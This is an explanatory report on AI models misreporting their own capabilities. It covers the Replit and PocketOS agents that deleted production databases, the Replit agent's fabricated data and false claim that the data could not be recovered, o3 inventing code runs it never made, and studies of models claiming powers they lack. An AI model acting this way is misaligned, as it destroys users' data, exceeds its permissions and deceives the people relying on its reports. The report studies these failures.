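# Do AI models misreport their own capabilities?

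## What does it mean for a model to misreport its own capabilities?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models on very large amounts of writing and sell assistants that run on them, of which ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known. People give the assistants work to do, and the replies often contain statements about the assistant itself: that it can do the job, that it can't, that nobody could, or that the job is finished. A model misreports its capabilities when a statement of this sort is false. (Reports of finished work belong here because they are claims about what the model has just managed to do.)

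### The model and the software around it

On its own, a model only produces text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a model answers one prompt and stops, with no memory between calls. To do anything beyond producing text, it needs tools, which are functions outside the model, such as a web search, a database query or a mail server. The harness is the software that connects the model to its tools. It gives the model instructions and a description of each tool, carries out the model's requests, records past steps and determines when to stop. Some engineers use "harness" only for the part that runs this loop and call the instructions and tool descriptions "scaffolding". This section uses the broader sense, common in commercial products, which covers everything except the model. The context is the text given to the model: its instructions,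 the conversation so far and the results of its tool calls.

An agent is a model that a harness runs in a loop, so that it can act on files, databases or websites and respond to what happens. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) welcomed a similar definition from an Anthropic employee, "models using tools in a loop". People still use the word loosely, however. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* reports that some customers mean a system that works on its own for long periods, while others mean one that follows a more prescribed path.

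Suppose a user types "Email Dana that the meeting has moved to three." In a product with a mail tool, the harness has already put a description of the tool into the context, including its fields for recipient, subject and body. The model writes a request in that format, and the harness passes it to the mail server and adds the server's reply to the context. The model then writes "I've sent the email", which is true. In a product without a mail tool, the same model may still write "I've sent the email", because it can produce that sentence without access to a mail server, but the claim would be false.

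Philosophers describe this gap as one between general and specific ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) illustrates it with a trained tennis player who is miles from any court and has no racket. She has the general ability to serve but not the specific ability, because she is in no position to serve now. Similarly, a model without a mail tool can write a good request but has nowhere to send it. This is only an analogy, because the encyclopedia reserves "ability" for agents, meaning beings that act. Still, a user who asks "Can you email Dana?" is asking about specific ability, so an answer about general ability doesn't help them.

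### Four kinds of statement

A claim of ability is a statement that the model can do something or is doing it. For example, a chatbot makes a false claim of ability if it writes "I'll remind you on Friday" but has no scheduler and no way to start a conversation, so the reminder never comes.

A model denies an ability when it says it can't do something. "I can't open PDF files" is a false denial if the software running the model includes a PDF reader. The user may never discover the error, because they take the file elsewhere. By contrast, a user who is promised a reminder the model can't send can tell the claim was false when the reminder doesn't arrive.

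"Photos deleted from that phone are gone for good" is a claim of impossibility about the phone. If the phone keeps deleted pictures in a folder for thirty days, the statement is false, even if the model is right that none of its own tools can reach the phone. "There is no way to restore this" is worded much like "I have no way to restore this", but it is a claim about the world rather than about one set of tools, and evidence for the narrower claim is weak evidence for the broader one. In July 2025, a coding agent on the platform Replit made a claim of impossibility about a deleted database that turned out to be recoverable.

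The last kind is a report of work done, such as "I ran the tests and they all pass." The evidence is usually available, because the harness records each tool call and its result. If the record shows three failed tests, or no test run at all, the agent's report is false.

Sorting real statements into these kinds requires care, because people also say "I can't" to decline a request. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) sorts refusals from public training datasets under two broad headings. "Should not" refusals are based on law, privacy, explicit content and similar grounds. "Cannot" refusals are based on a missing channel (a text-only model asked for a picture), a missing skill, missing information or a faulty request. The "cannot" heading combines two of the kinds above, since a missing skill is a fact about the model, but nobody could follow a contradictory instruction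 or answer a question whose answer is unknown. A refusal can also belong under both headings, as when a user asks a text-only model for a graphic image.

A model that says "I can't" may mean "I won't." In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and used another model to classify the 3,200 responses, checking its labels against human ones. In 77% of cases, the model's response did not deliver what the user had asked for. Of those responses, 70% gave an ethical reason, 6% cited the model's rules, 1% claimed a lack of capability and 23% gave no reason. The study's coding rules put "I can't help with that" in the last group, along with "As an AI, I cannot fulfill this request," because mentioning being an AI doesn't count as a reason. Refusals without a reason were the norm for some older models, and made up 92% of GPT-4o's refusals. A researcher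 who counted every "I can't" in these responses as a denial of ability would therefore have been counting refusals almost every time. Because the prompts were all harmful, the 1% figure doesn't carry over to ordinary requests, where a model is far more likely to decline because it lacks a tool or skill.

### Capability as a success rate

Some capabilities are close to yes-or-no facts. For example, a model with no email tool can't send an email, however often it tries. Most capabilities are less clear-cut, because assistants usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same request can produce a correct answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Small changes in wording, tools or instructions also affect the results. In this report, capability therefore means what a model can do with given tools, instructions and number of attempts, usually expressed as a success rate.

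Recent technical papers differ on where along that scale "can" begins. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present when the model's average score across many questions and many phrasings of the instructions stays significantly above a baseline and survives minor rewording. It also separates latent capabilities, which a better prompt or a direct adjustment of the model's internal activity will bring out, from absent ones, which need further training. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds for the probability that a model solves a particular problem. It treats success as statistically impossible below a vanishingly small value, ε, and as reliable above a higher value, δ. Between the thresholds, results vary widely and a correct answer may be a lucky guess.

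The conditions matter as much as the threshold. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which concerns models that handle images as well as text, defines capability on a task X as

Cap(X; a) = P(X = 1 | do(A = a)),

the probability of success when an experimenter puts the steps that X depends on into state a. Adding up a photographed receipt, for instance, depends on reading the prices correctly. The experimenter can leave the model to read them, supply the right prices or supply wrong ones, and will probably get three different success rates. "The model can add up receipts" doesn't tell anyone which of them to expect.

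Suppose, then, that a model passes a certain task 22 times in 100 and writes "I can do this."

| What the sentence might mean | Is it true at 22 in 100? |
|---|---|
| Success is possible | Yes |
| The model does better than guessing | Yes, if the task is to write a working program, where guesses almost never succeed. No, if it is a question with four options, where guessing scores 25 |
| The next attempt will succeed | No, 78 times in 100 |
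| The model succeeds reliably | No, on any ordinary idea of reliable |
| At least one of ten attempts will succeed | Yes, about 92 times in 100 |
| The model would succeed reliably with better tools or instructions | The figure of 22 doesn't settle it |

If a model succeeds on 22% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.78¹⁰) and about a 53% chance in three. Extra attempts help only if someone can recognise which one succeeded. A programmer with a good set of tests can discard the failures, but a person who asks ten times for the date of an obscure treaty may get perhaps two correct answers and have no way to tell which they are.

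On the weakest reading, "I can do this" means only that success is possible. The Stanford entry on abilities calls this simple ability, and anyone who rolls a six with a fair die had it. Intentional ability requires some control over the result. A fair die comes up six about 17 times in 100, which is not very far below the model's 22 successes in 100. Someone who hires a plumber on the strength of "I can do this" expects a better success rate than that, so on the everyday reading the model's sentence is false. But "I can't do this" would also describe the model poorly, because it succeeds more than one time in five. An accurate report would give the success rate.

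A score of 22% on a test of 100 different tasks might come from a model that always passes 22 of them and always fails the rest. "I can do this" would then be either true or false of each task. A single failure doesn't show that the claim is false, however. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns against treating one failed item as a missing capability, because the cause may be an unlucky run, an ambiguous question or a fault in the software that extracts the answer. The paper instead looks for patterns across groups of similar test items.

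### False, misleading, lying

Showing that a statement is false doesn't show that it is a lie. On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to lie is to tell someone else something you believe is false, intending them to believe it.

The list does not include falsity. In a Sartre story that the entry cites, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the man is somewhere else and wants to mislead them, but the comrade happens to be there, so the prisoner has lied by saying something true. More often, someone sincerely passes on a false report, which is not a lie. Recovering the data would therefore prove that a claim of impossibility was false, but not whether it was a lie.

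A true statement can also mislead. In the entry's example, Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex, Valentino, this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but she went out with him last night. An agent that runs two of forty tests and writes "The tests I ran all pass" also misleads with a true statement, whether or not it intends to. Failing to mention the other thirty-eight would not be a lie under the traditional definition, which requires a statement.

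*Lying and Deception* notes that several philosophers no longer think lying requires an intention to deceive, as this definition does, and others would count Mary's answer as a lie. The addressee condition matters for AI systems because they increasingly report to one another, and under it nobody can lie to a listener they believe is not a person. Oddly, an agent that sends another agent a false work report might therefore not be lying, even if it met every other condition.

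### Ignorance, hallucination and strategic misrepresentation

The larger difficulty is that the definition depends on belief and intention, and it is disputed whether language models have either. The three explanations for false statements about capability can be stated without using either word. They are easiest to compare using one example, in which an assistant in a file-storage product writes "There is no earlier version of this document", although the service keeps every version for thirty days.

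One possible explanation is ignorance, meaning that the model lacked the information it needed to answer correctly. Its training text and context may not have mentioned the thirty days. Or the harness may have supplied an outdated description of the service that ruled out earlier versions, which would have given the model decent grounds for its false statement.

On the hallucination account, the model stated something plausible as fact without adequate grounds. People write things like "There is no earlier version" in exchanges about lost files, and the model wrote it without checking.

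Ignorance and hallucination can occur together. Ignorance would explain why the model had no correct answer, and hallucination why it gave a confident answer anyway when it could have written "I don't know" or looked the matter up. Either can also occur alone. The model with the out-of-date description was ignorant but did not hallucinate. A model that writes that there are no versions, right after a tool has given it the full list, may have hallucinated even though the information was in its context.

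A misreport is strategic misrepresentation if the model represented the truth but said otherwise because doing so served some end. In the storage case, this would mean that the list of versions was in the context and the model registered it internally, but denied it because, for example, its instructions put great weight on closing support requests quickly. This explanation is the closest to lying, but it doesn't always involve a lie, because the end may be only to close the request, not to make the user believe something false.

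A model that strategically misrepresents a fact can't be ignorant of it. But the sentence about the document is word for word the same under all three explanations, so tests to tell them apart have to vary what the model has been told or what it stands to gain, or examine its internal workings.

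## What happened when an AI agent said a deleted database could not be restored?

The file-storage example is invented, but a real agent made a similar claim in July 2025. After deleting a database of about 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies, it told the owner that the records could not be restored, but he was able to restore them.

The agent belonged to Replit, a company whose website lets people build and run software in a browser. Users describe what they want in ordinary language and the agent writes the code, which programmers call "vibe coding". According to the technology site The Stack, the agent ran on two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The database belonged to Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, an online community for founders of software companies. He posted about the project on X almost every day, with screenshots of his exchanges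 with the agent, and most of what outsiders know about the incident comes from those posts.

### Nine days in July

Lemkin started posting on 11 July and gave himself 30 days to build a working app, Gil reported in *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session*. At first he was delighted. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) quotes a post of 17 July in which he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. In three and a half days he had run up $607.70 in charges on top of his $25 monthly plan, but said he wasn't even mad about it.

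According to Gil, the agent had already started producing fake reports and inventing people on day four. On 17 July, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Lemkin complained that the agent "kept covering up bugs and issues by creating fake data, fake reports". He also accused it of lying about a unit test, a small automatic check that one piece of code works.

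Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software, but it existed only as an instruction in the conversation. Replit had no switch for a freeze, and SaaStr's account of the incident says Replit's design made a true one impossible to enforce. The agent could still run commands, and it could run them on live data because the app had only one database. Programmers normally test changes on a development database, separate from the production database that real users depend on. SaaStr admits it never thought the two would be the same.

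The agent later wrote that it had seen database queries come back empty, had "panicked", and had run the command `npm run db:push` without asking. In projects like this one, that command usually changes a database's structure to match the code, which can destroy data. Lemkin posted about the deletion on 18 July. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes his question to the agent: "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent answered yes and said it had destroyed the records of 1,206 executives and "1,196+" companies. When Lemkin asked it to score the severity out of 100, it answered 95.

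Lemkin also asked the agent about restoring the data. According to his post, reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), the agent "assured" him that Replit's rollback feature did not support databases. It also said a rollback was impossible in this case because it had destroyed all versions of the database. Lemkin tried one anyway. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote. LatestLY's copy of the post is dated 18 July and The Register gives 19 July, possibly because of time zones. Either way, the false statement went uncorrected for at most a day or two.

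Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on X on 20 July. He called the deletion "unacceptable" and said Replit had backups and a one-click restore for a project's entire state. He also said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs" and that Replit had begun separating development and production databases automatically. He offered Lemkin a refund and promised a postmortem, a written investigation of the failure.

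### Backups and rollbacks

A backup is a copy of data, preferably stored separately so that one accident can't destroy both the copy and the original. A rollback returns a system to an earlier state, and doesn't require a separate copy if the system keeps a record of its past changes. People use the two words loosely. Masad, for example, wrote of "backups" and then described what Replit's documentation calls a rollback.

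Replit's agent saves a checkpoint whenever it reaches a milestone. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* compares checkpoints to save points in a video game. Until May 2025, two months before Lemkin's project, a user who went back to an earlier checkpoint got the old code but not the old data. *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025), written for Neon, the company that supplies Replit's databases, explains how this changed. Replit (2025) announced the new feature, called "time travel", in its release notes of 16 May and recommended it as a way to "recover from missteps".

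It works because Neon records every change to the data and keeps the record, typically for up to seven days. If a user picks a checkpoint from three days ago, Neon creates a branch, a version of the database that points to the data as it stood then, without copying everything. Replit loads the code it saved at the same checkpoint and connects it to the branch. The user can then try the old version of the app without affecting the current one. If they decide to go back permanently, the branch replaces the current database.

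A command that empties the current database therefore does not delete its history. Replit provided the database for Lemkin's app, so his records of executives and companies were presumably still in Neon's history when the agent told him that every version was gone.

The seven-day limit made the agent's false statement more dangerous. If Lemkin had believed it and started collecting the contacts again by hand, the history might well have expired before he checked, and the data would then have been unrecoverable. SaaStr says the false information "nearly prevented data recovery".

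### What the agent could have known

Lemkin reported that the agent claimed that rollback didn't cover databases and that it had destroyed all the versions. The claim about rollback is much easier to explain.

The agent's claim would have been roughly true of Replit until May 2025, when Replit launched a feature for restoring databases, and it is still true of many other systems. Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, doesn't record what is in a database, so going back to last week's code doesn't bring back last week's customer records. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in the same month that Replit launched the feature. Developers gather a model's training text before they release the model, so neither model can have learned much about the feature from that text. Their general knowledge of code and databases would have wrongly suggested that the database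 could not be restored.

A harness can fill this kind of gap by giving the agent up-to-date documentation. Masad's remark about internal documents suggests that Replit's harness had not done so, although the answer was public. The Stack quotes Replit's quick-start guide, which told users that a rollback undoes edits "as well as any database changes". Masad said that Replit's fix would "force" the agent to search the company's documentation, which leaves unclear whether the agent previously had no way to search or had one and did not use it. The mistake would be ignorance if the agent had no access to the guide, but closer to hallucination if it could have looked and instead gave a confident answer from general knowledge.

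The guide also says that a rollback "affects your entire development environment", which might have misled a careful reader. Lemkin had lost live data, so the reader could reasonably have concluded that a rollback wouldn't help. That would have been wrong, because Lemkin's app used the same database for development and live data.

The agent's statement about rollback would be more accurate for an app built on Replit today. The company has since separated the development and production databases, which made the deletion much harder to repeat. According to its current documentation, a rollback leaves the database alone unless the user ticks a box. Even then, it restores only the development database. Recovering production data requires a separate procedure called a point-in-time restore. Replit also now gives the agent a read-only copy of the production data for most apps.

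So someone who had read the guide but didn't fully understand Lemkin's set-up could have made the statement in good faith. But the guide's wording probably wasn't why the agent made it. If Masad was right that the agent had no proper documentation, it probably never saw the phrase. The agent had also just wiped live data from a development session, which was strong evidence that the development and live environments shared a database.

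The agent's claim that it had destroyed all the versions is harder to excuse. Neither the quick-start guide nor Neon's description of how the history works supports it. The agent could have had good grounds for the claim only if it had checked the list of versions and found it empty, and the list can't have been empty, because the rollback then worked. The claim was also about the agent's own actions, so it resembles a false work report as much as a claim of impossibility. Missing documentation would explain why the agent didn't know that old versions existed, but not why it reported destroying them. However, Lemkin's post paraphrases the agent, which may have put the point more tentatively.

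### Lied, made it up or didn't know

Lemkin was unsure why the agent had told him this. Fortune reports that he thought it might have fabricated its answer or been unaware of the recovery options, which correspond fairly closely to hallucination and ignorance. In a LinkedIn video quoted in Cybernews' *AI coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users* (2025), he said, "It finally admitted it lied on purpose." That would be strategic misrepresentation, but the evidence for it is thin. He was talking about a whole weekend of trouble with the agent, so the admission may have had nothing to do with the rollback. A model can also generate a confession because it is plausible text, even if it is false.

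By the time he spoke to Fortune, he was using the word more loosely. He said that all AIs "lie" (the quotation marks are his), and that if he had understood this better, he would have challenged the agent and found out that it was wrong.

Replit's explanations also differ, though they are compatible. Masad's comment about documents suggests that the agent lacked the relevant information. SFist (2025) reports that the company attributed the false claim to "hallucination", but the article quotes only that word and doesn't say who at Replit used it or where. In *Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It* (2025), by The Cyber Express, a Replit spokesperson discussed hallucination as a general problem, calling it "an ongoing battle" to improve prompts and give models reliable context. The spokesperson said that the main protection was to keep the agent inside the development environment.

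The promised postmortem might have settled the matter, but the nearest thing to it is a 589-word Replit blog post, summarised in Plushcap's *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding*. The post names Lemkin and presents several changes as ways to prevent a repeat, including separate databases, a chat-only mode and an agent that is better at consulting documentation before it responds. Judging by the summary, the post is closer to a product announcement than to an investigation, which would normally give the commands, the times and the cause.

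### Contradictions in the coverage

Accounts of the incident differ on how it ended, and two of them are wrong. The incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, records "permanent data loss" in its entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025). California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* says Lemkin was left "with no ability to roll back the changes", but a few lines later reports Masad's statement that Replit had backups. Most likely, both accounts repeated the agent's claim as fact, either directly or from Lemkin's early posts.

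Outlets that agree the data was recovered disagree about who recovered it. Fortune and Gil credit Lemkin. SFist reports that Replit confirmed a restore from backup. The opening of Fast Company's interview with Masad, reproduced in the Spanish-language blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, says that "Replit was able to recover Lemkin's data". The best evidence here is Lemkin's own post at the time, which says that the rollback worked after the agent had told him it wouldn't. Replit built the rollback feature and users operate it, so both versions may describe the same rollback.

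The dispute about invented records matters more. Several reports say that the agent made up about 4,000 people, and some present this as an attempt to hide the deletion. SFist says that the agent tried to cover up the incident "by fabricating reports and user data", and the OECD entry says much the same. If so, the agent would have deleted the records, replaced them with fake ones and then denied that the originals could be recovered, which would look a lot like a strategy.

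The dates don't support this version. Gil puts the invented people on day four, several days before the deletion. Lemkin's complaint about "fake data" on day eight concerned bugs. The figure of 4,000 comes from his LinkedIn video, and The Register lists it among "other errors" without giving a date. SaaStr accuses the agent of trying to conceal the deletion but doesn't mention invented records. The fakes probably came before the deletion and covered up faulty software, though nobody has published a dated log that would prove it.

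Accounts of Lemkin's eleven warnings in capital letters have changed in the same way. In SaaStr's account, he was warning against changing code during the freeze. The Register quotes the warnings directly after mentioning the 4,000 fictional people, so they seem to be about the fake records. A reader who combines the articles could believe that he told the agent eleven times not to delete the database.

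The agent's confession also includes the doubtful claim that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds", which several outlets repeated. Lemkin had been building the app for nine days. The contact data may have taken longer to assemble, but the claim is a large exaggeration for the app itself, and that is a reason not to treat the rest of the confession as a reliable account. The Stack also doubts the scale of the disaster and thinks "production" is a grand word for a quickly made pet project.

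### PocketOS, and a loss that was partly real

Nine months later, another agent said a deletion was irreversible, and again the data was recovered. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, Cursor, a commercial coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database on 24 April 2026. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking.

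Jer Crane, who founded PocketOS, described the events in a long post on X, which Raj follows in *Claude's AI agent goes rogue, deletes firm's entire database in 9 seconds*. The agent was doing a routine task when it came across a login credential that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage that PocketOS rented from the hosting company Railway, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token only to manage web addresses, but it could also be used to delete storage. A single command deleted the production database and the volume's backups, and Railway's system didn't require confirmation.

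When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that deleting a database volume was "the most destructive, irreversible action possible", worse than a force push, which overwrites the shared history of a codebase. It also said it had guessed instead of checking and had not read Railway's documentation on how volumes behave. So by its own account it had no particular knowledge of what Railway could undo.

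Crane had his own reason to think the data was gone, since the backups had disappeared too. PocketOS resumed work from a three-month-old copy. Customers had lost reservations and new sign-ups, and some couldn't find records for people arriving to collect their cars. Then Railway got in touch and restored everything, as Landymore reports in *Claude Deleted a Company’s Entire Database*.

The agent's error was smaller here than in Lemkin's case. Replit offered a rollback that Lemkin could operate himself, and the agent told him it wouldn't work. Neither Crane nor the agent seems to have had such an option, and only Railway could recover the data. "Irreversible" was therefore a fair description from their position, but it was false. The agent also used the word when explaining why it had acted, and engineers often call an action irreversible just to mean that it needs care. In the parts of the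 exchange that the press quoted, Crane had not asked whether the data could be recovered.

Deleted data can't always be recovered. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that in July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's production environment for a test environment and destroyed the database. The headline quotes the agent as saying, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame." Only part of the data was recovered from backups. If the agent had promised a full recovery, it would have misled this developer as badly as Replit's agent misled Lemkin.

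### Incident reports as evidence

Good evidence supports the central fact of the Replit case, that an agent on a widely used product told a user his data was unrecoverable when it wasn't. Lemkin reported the agent's claim and the successful rollback within a day or two. Masad had reason to dispute a damaging story, but he confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and that a restore was available. Soto's article describing the database rollback appeared two months before anyone had a motive to argue about it.

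The number of articles adds little to the evidence. SFist's report draws on SFGate, PCMag, Tom's Hardware and Gizmodo, but all of the coverage goes back to the same posts by Lemkin. In the PocketOS case, Landymore warns that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's own diagnosis of the failure. Details can also change as outlets repeat the story. Landymore attributes the line "and that's exactly what I did", about guessing, to the agent, while Raj's article attributes it to Crane, as though the founder had guessed and wiped his own database.

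A more serious limitation of the screenshots is that Lemkin did not post his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, as The Stack points out. Without these, outsiders cannot tell whether an earlier tool result had mentioned checkpoints, or how he had phrased the question about recovery. His question about the deletion already accused the agent, and by then the conversation was full of rebukes and talk of catastrophe. A model continuing such a conversation might well produce "all versions are destroyed" because it matches the tone, though that is only a guess.

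The rollback may have made the evidence worse. Soto explains that going back to a checkpoint also resets the agent to what it "knew at that point in time". If Lemkin asked the agent after the rollback why it had said that recovery was impossible, the agent may no longer have had that statement in context, though it could still have produced a fluent explanation.

Even complete transcripts of these cases wouldn't show how often agents make false statements about recovery, because cases become public haphazardly. Jack Vanlightly, who discusses the Replit case on his blog, writes that he "stumbled on" another a few days later, in which Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted the files of a user called Anurag Gupta. People post about an agent when something dramatic happens, not when it correctly tells them to click "Rollback to here". That would make false claims look more common than they are. But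 some false claims never come to light, because a user who believes the data has gone has no reason to try to restore it. Lemkin found out that the agent's claim was false only because he ignored what it had told him.

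## How often do models claim abilities they lack or deny abilities they have?

Unlike press reports, experiments can measure how often models misstate their abilities, at least in the situations tested. An experimenter who knows exactly which tools a model has can send it the same request many times and count the replies that are wrong about those tools.

How often models misreport their abilities varies enormously between situations. In a study from July 2026, GPT-5.6 claimed powers it didn't have in all 100 of its replies to a quarrel over a restaurant table, but in none of its 100 replies to a quarrel about a dog that had injured someone's hand, so no single rate describes even this one model. There is much less evidence on how often models deny abilities they have than on how often they claim abilities they lack.

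### Assistants that offer to call the police

The restaurant and dog examples come from Lee (2026), *Protective Capacity Hallucination*. Lee told eight models that they were assistants at a water park, bar, restaurant, park or library, or on a plane, and then described someone who needed help. Lee named the role in the instructions but didn't specify what the assistant could or couldn't do. The models had no tools, so they could only write text.

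Most scenarios came in two formats. In the first, one person tells the assistant what happened and asks for help. In the second, the people involved argue in front of the assistant. In the water park scenario, a stranger touches a visitor's leg in the pool and says the contact was invited. The visitor kicks out, and the fight that follows ends with injuries from a parasol. There were 17 combinations of scenario and format, including three about violence between partners. Lee ran each combination 100 times on each model, for a total of 13,600 sessions.

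A response counted as a false claim if the model presented itself as doing, or able to do, something it had no means of doing. For example, "I'll call the police" and "I'll dispatch paramedics" counted, but telling the visitor to find a member of staff who would then call the police did not. An automatic classifier labeled the responses first, but its agreement with human labels ranged from about 70% to 95%, so two people relabeled them all. They agreed on 98% of the labels and settled the rest by discussion.

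The table gives the percentage of sessions with a false claim. The first two columns of figures average six scenarios set in the water park, bar, restaurant, park and library. The last column averages two scenarios about disputes between partners.

| Model | One person's account | Dispute at a venue | Dispute between partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 97 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 18 | 100 | 20 |
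| GPT-5.6 | 16 | 44 | 0 |
| Grok 4.5 | 18 | 77 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 | 93 | 0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 34 | 48 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 48 | 98 | 29 |
| Mistral Large | 4 | 81 | 6 |

The format made a large difference. When the water-park visitor alone described the unwanted touching, five of the eight models made no false claims. When the visitor and the stranger argued about it, seven of the eight made a false claim in 98 to 100% of sessions, and GPT-5.6 made none.

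On average, every model made more false claims when it faced a dispute. If the format had no effect and each model were equally likely to move in either direction, all eight would move the same way only 2 times in 256, which gives the p-value of 0.0078 that Lee reports. That is the lowest value the test can produce with eight models, so it shows that the direction is consistent but doesn't measure the size of the effect. Some single scenarios were exceptions. In a milder quarrel over a poolside spot, Qwen's rate of false claims fell from 100% with one speaker to 37% with two.

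More serious situations don't necessarily produce more false claims. When one person described the poolside quarrel, GPT-5.6 made a false claim in 95% of sessions, and Gemini and Grok did so in all of them. None of the three made any when one person described the unwanted touching, which is a more serious complaint.

The scenarios about partners were the most violent and produced the fewest false claims. When one partner described being hit by a thrown phone, no model made any. In a dispute involving a blade and a head injury, the rate of false claims was 0 to 6% for five models, 10% for Claude, 17% for Gemma and 40% for Gemini. In a more evenly matched dispute, Gemma's rate was 40%. The paper's abstract describes the rates as "floor levels in all eight models", which is true of Grok and Llama but an exaggeration for Gemini and Gemma.

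Lee counted any wording that implied the model could act, including the offer "do you want me to call the staff?" Such an offer is a false claim of ability, since the model can't call anyone. But a rate of 100% doesn't mean the model said every time that help was coming. The published rates don't separate offers to call from statements that help is on its way, although someone who believes paramedics are already coming is in more danger than someone who has been offered a phone call.

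### Unstated limits or role-play?

Lee blames the way developers set up assistants. They give the model a role but don't list its abilities, so it infers them from the role. A human assistant at a water park could radio for a guard, so the model writes that it is radioing for one. If Lee is right, the remedy is for developers to state what the assistant can't do.

The limits were unstated in all 17 combinations, so this can't explain why the rate was 0% in one and 100% in another. Lee argues that safety training has taught models a standard response to some situations, above all violence between partners, and that they claim abilities they lack where they have no such response. Lee acknowledges that this is inferred from the models' behaviour, because the developers don't publish their training data.

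Figures on crisis hotlines give this explanation some support. When one partner described the violence, the models recommended a hotline in 76 to 100% of sessions and made no false claims. But in the dispute involving a blade, GPT-5.6, Grok and Llama never recommended a hotline and still made no false claims, so a practised hotline referral can't be the reason. They may have relied on other advice, such as urging the injured person to get medical help. Lee didn't count that advice because nearly every response in the study included it.

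A simpler possible explanation is that a couple arguing at home has no staff to summon, as a bar does, and a model might make fewer claims for that reason alone. Lee assigned the assistant to a particular facility in the other scenarios but mentions no such role in describing the ones about partners.

The more basic objection is that the models were acting. Lee told them to be a flight attendant's assistant, and they may have played the part without misjudging their real abilities. Some responses are hard to read as anything but acting. Gemma told a passenger with a coffee burn, "I'm going to gently fan your arm with my hand". When a crew member asked for help in the same scenario, Grok narrated hands-on care, such as applying a cold compress, in all 100 sessions. Claude and GPT-5.6 left the physical work to the crew member and made no false claims.

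Lee accepts that Grok was probably simulating on purpose and that this differs from filling a gap by accident, but counts both in the same rate. The broader reply to the objection is that a role is meant to set an assistant's tone, not let it invent physical actions, and that a real user might wait for help that isn't coming. That is a good reason to worry about the behaviour, but it doesn't settle whether the model was wrong about its abilities, because a false claim made in a role may be part of the performance.

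The evidence on role-play is mixed. The disputes came with an instruction about how to structure the response, and a scene with several speakers resembles a script, so the format may have encouraged the models to perform. But the disputes between partners used the same instruction and mostly produced few false claims. Many of the other responses weren't theatrical. An assistant with a working alert button would also write "I'll notify the staff", and Lee notes that the models may have learned such sentences from systems that could do what they said.

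The recommended fix, stating the model's limits in its instructions, may well help, but Lee never tested it. Lee could have added one sentence, such as "You can only write text and cannot contact anyone", and rerun the same 17 tests. The paper describes the low rates for partners as an "existence proof" that specifying limits works, but the instructions for partners didn't specify any limits.

Even a successful fix wouldn't rule out role-playing, since a model that is playing a part would also follow revised instructions. A better test would be to pause the role-play and ask, "Have you actually contacted anyone?" If the model answers that it is a text program and has called nobody, it was role-playing. The problem is more serious than role-play if the model still insists that the police are coming.

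Each scenario also had only one wording, so rewording it might change the figures considerably. The study shows that current models without tools will readily claim to act in the world when someone gives them a job that implies it, but not how often they do so in products that people use.

### The imaginary laptop and the missing chart

Models have also made similar claims without being asked to play a role. In April 2025, Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. They tested OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model (one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers), without giving it a tool for running code. It still claimed to have run code, in one case on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT", and to have copied the results into its answer.

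No such laptop existed. In another conversation, o3 gave a number that it said was a large prime it had checked by computer. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, the model blamed a copying error. These are false reports of work as well as false claims of ability, because the model described finishing work it had no means of doing. The Transluce team found the behaviour more often in OpenAI's reasoning models than in its other models. The team was deliberately looking for it, so the results don't show how often ordinary users encountered it.

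OpenAI later confirmed the problem in its *GPT-5 System Card*, the safety report published with that model in August 2025. It says that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions, reported tasks as complete when they weren't and "fabricate[d] prior experiences". It also reports several tests in which an honest model would have to admit that it couldn't do the job.

In one of them, OpenAI asked questions about charts from a public test called CharXiv, with all the charts removed. A model that answers anyway is implicitly claiming to see a chart that isn't there. OpenAI also disabled the model's web-browsing tools or made them return errors, and gave the model coding tasks with obstacles it couldn't remove, such as missing network access. The table shows the percentage of responses classified as deceptive.

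| Test | o3 | GPT-5 (reasoning version) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a missing chart | 87 | 9 |
| Questions that need a broken browsing tool | 61 | 11 |
| Coding tasks with an immovable obstacle | 47 | 17 |

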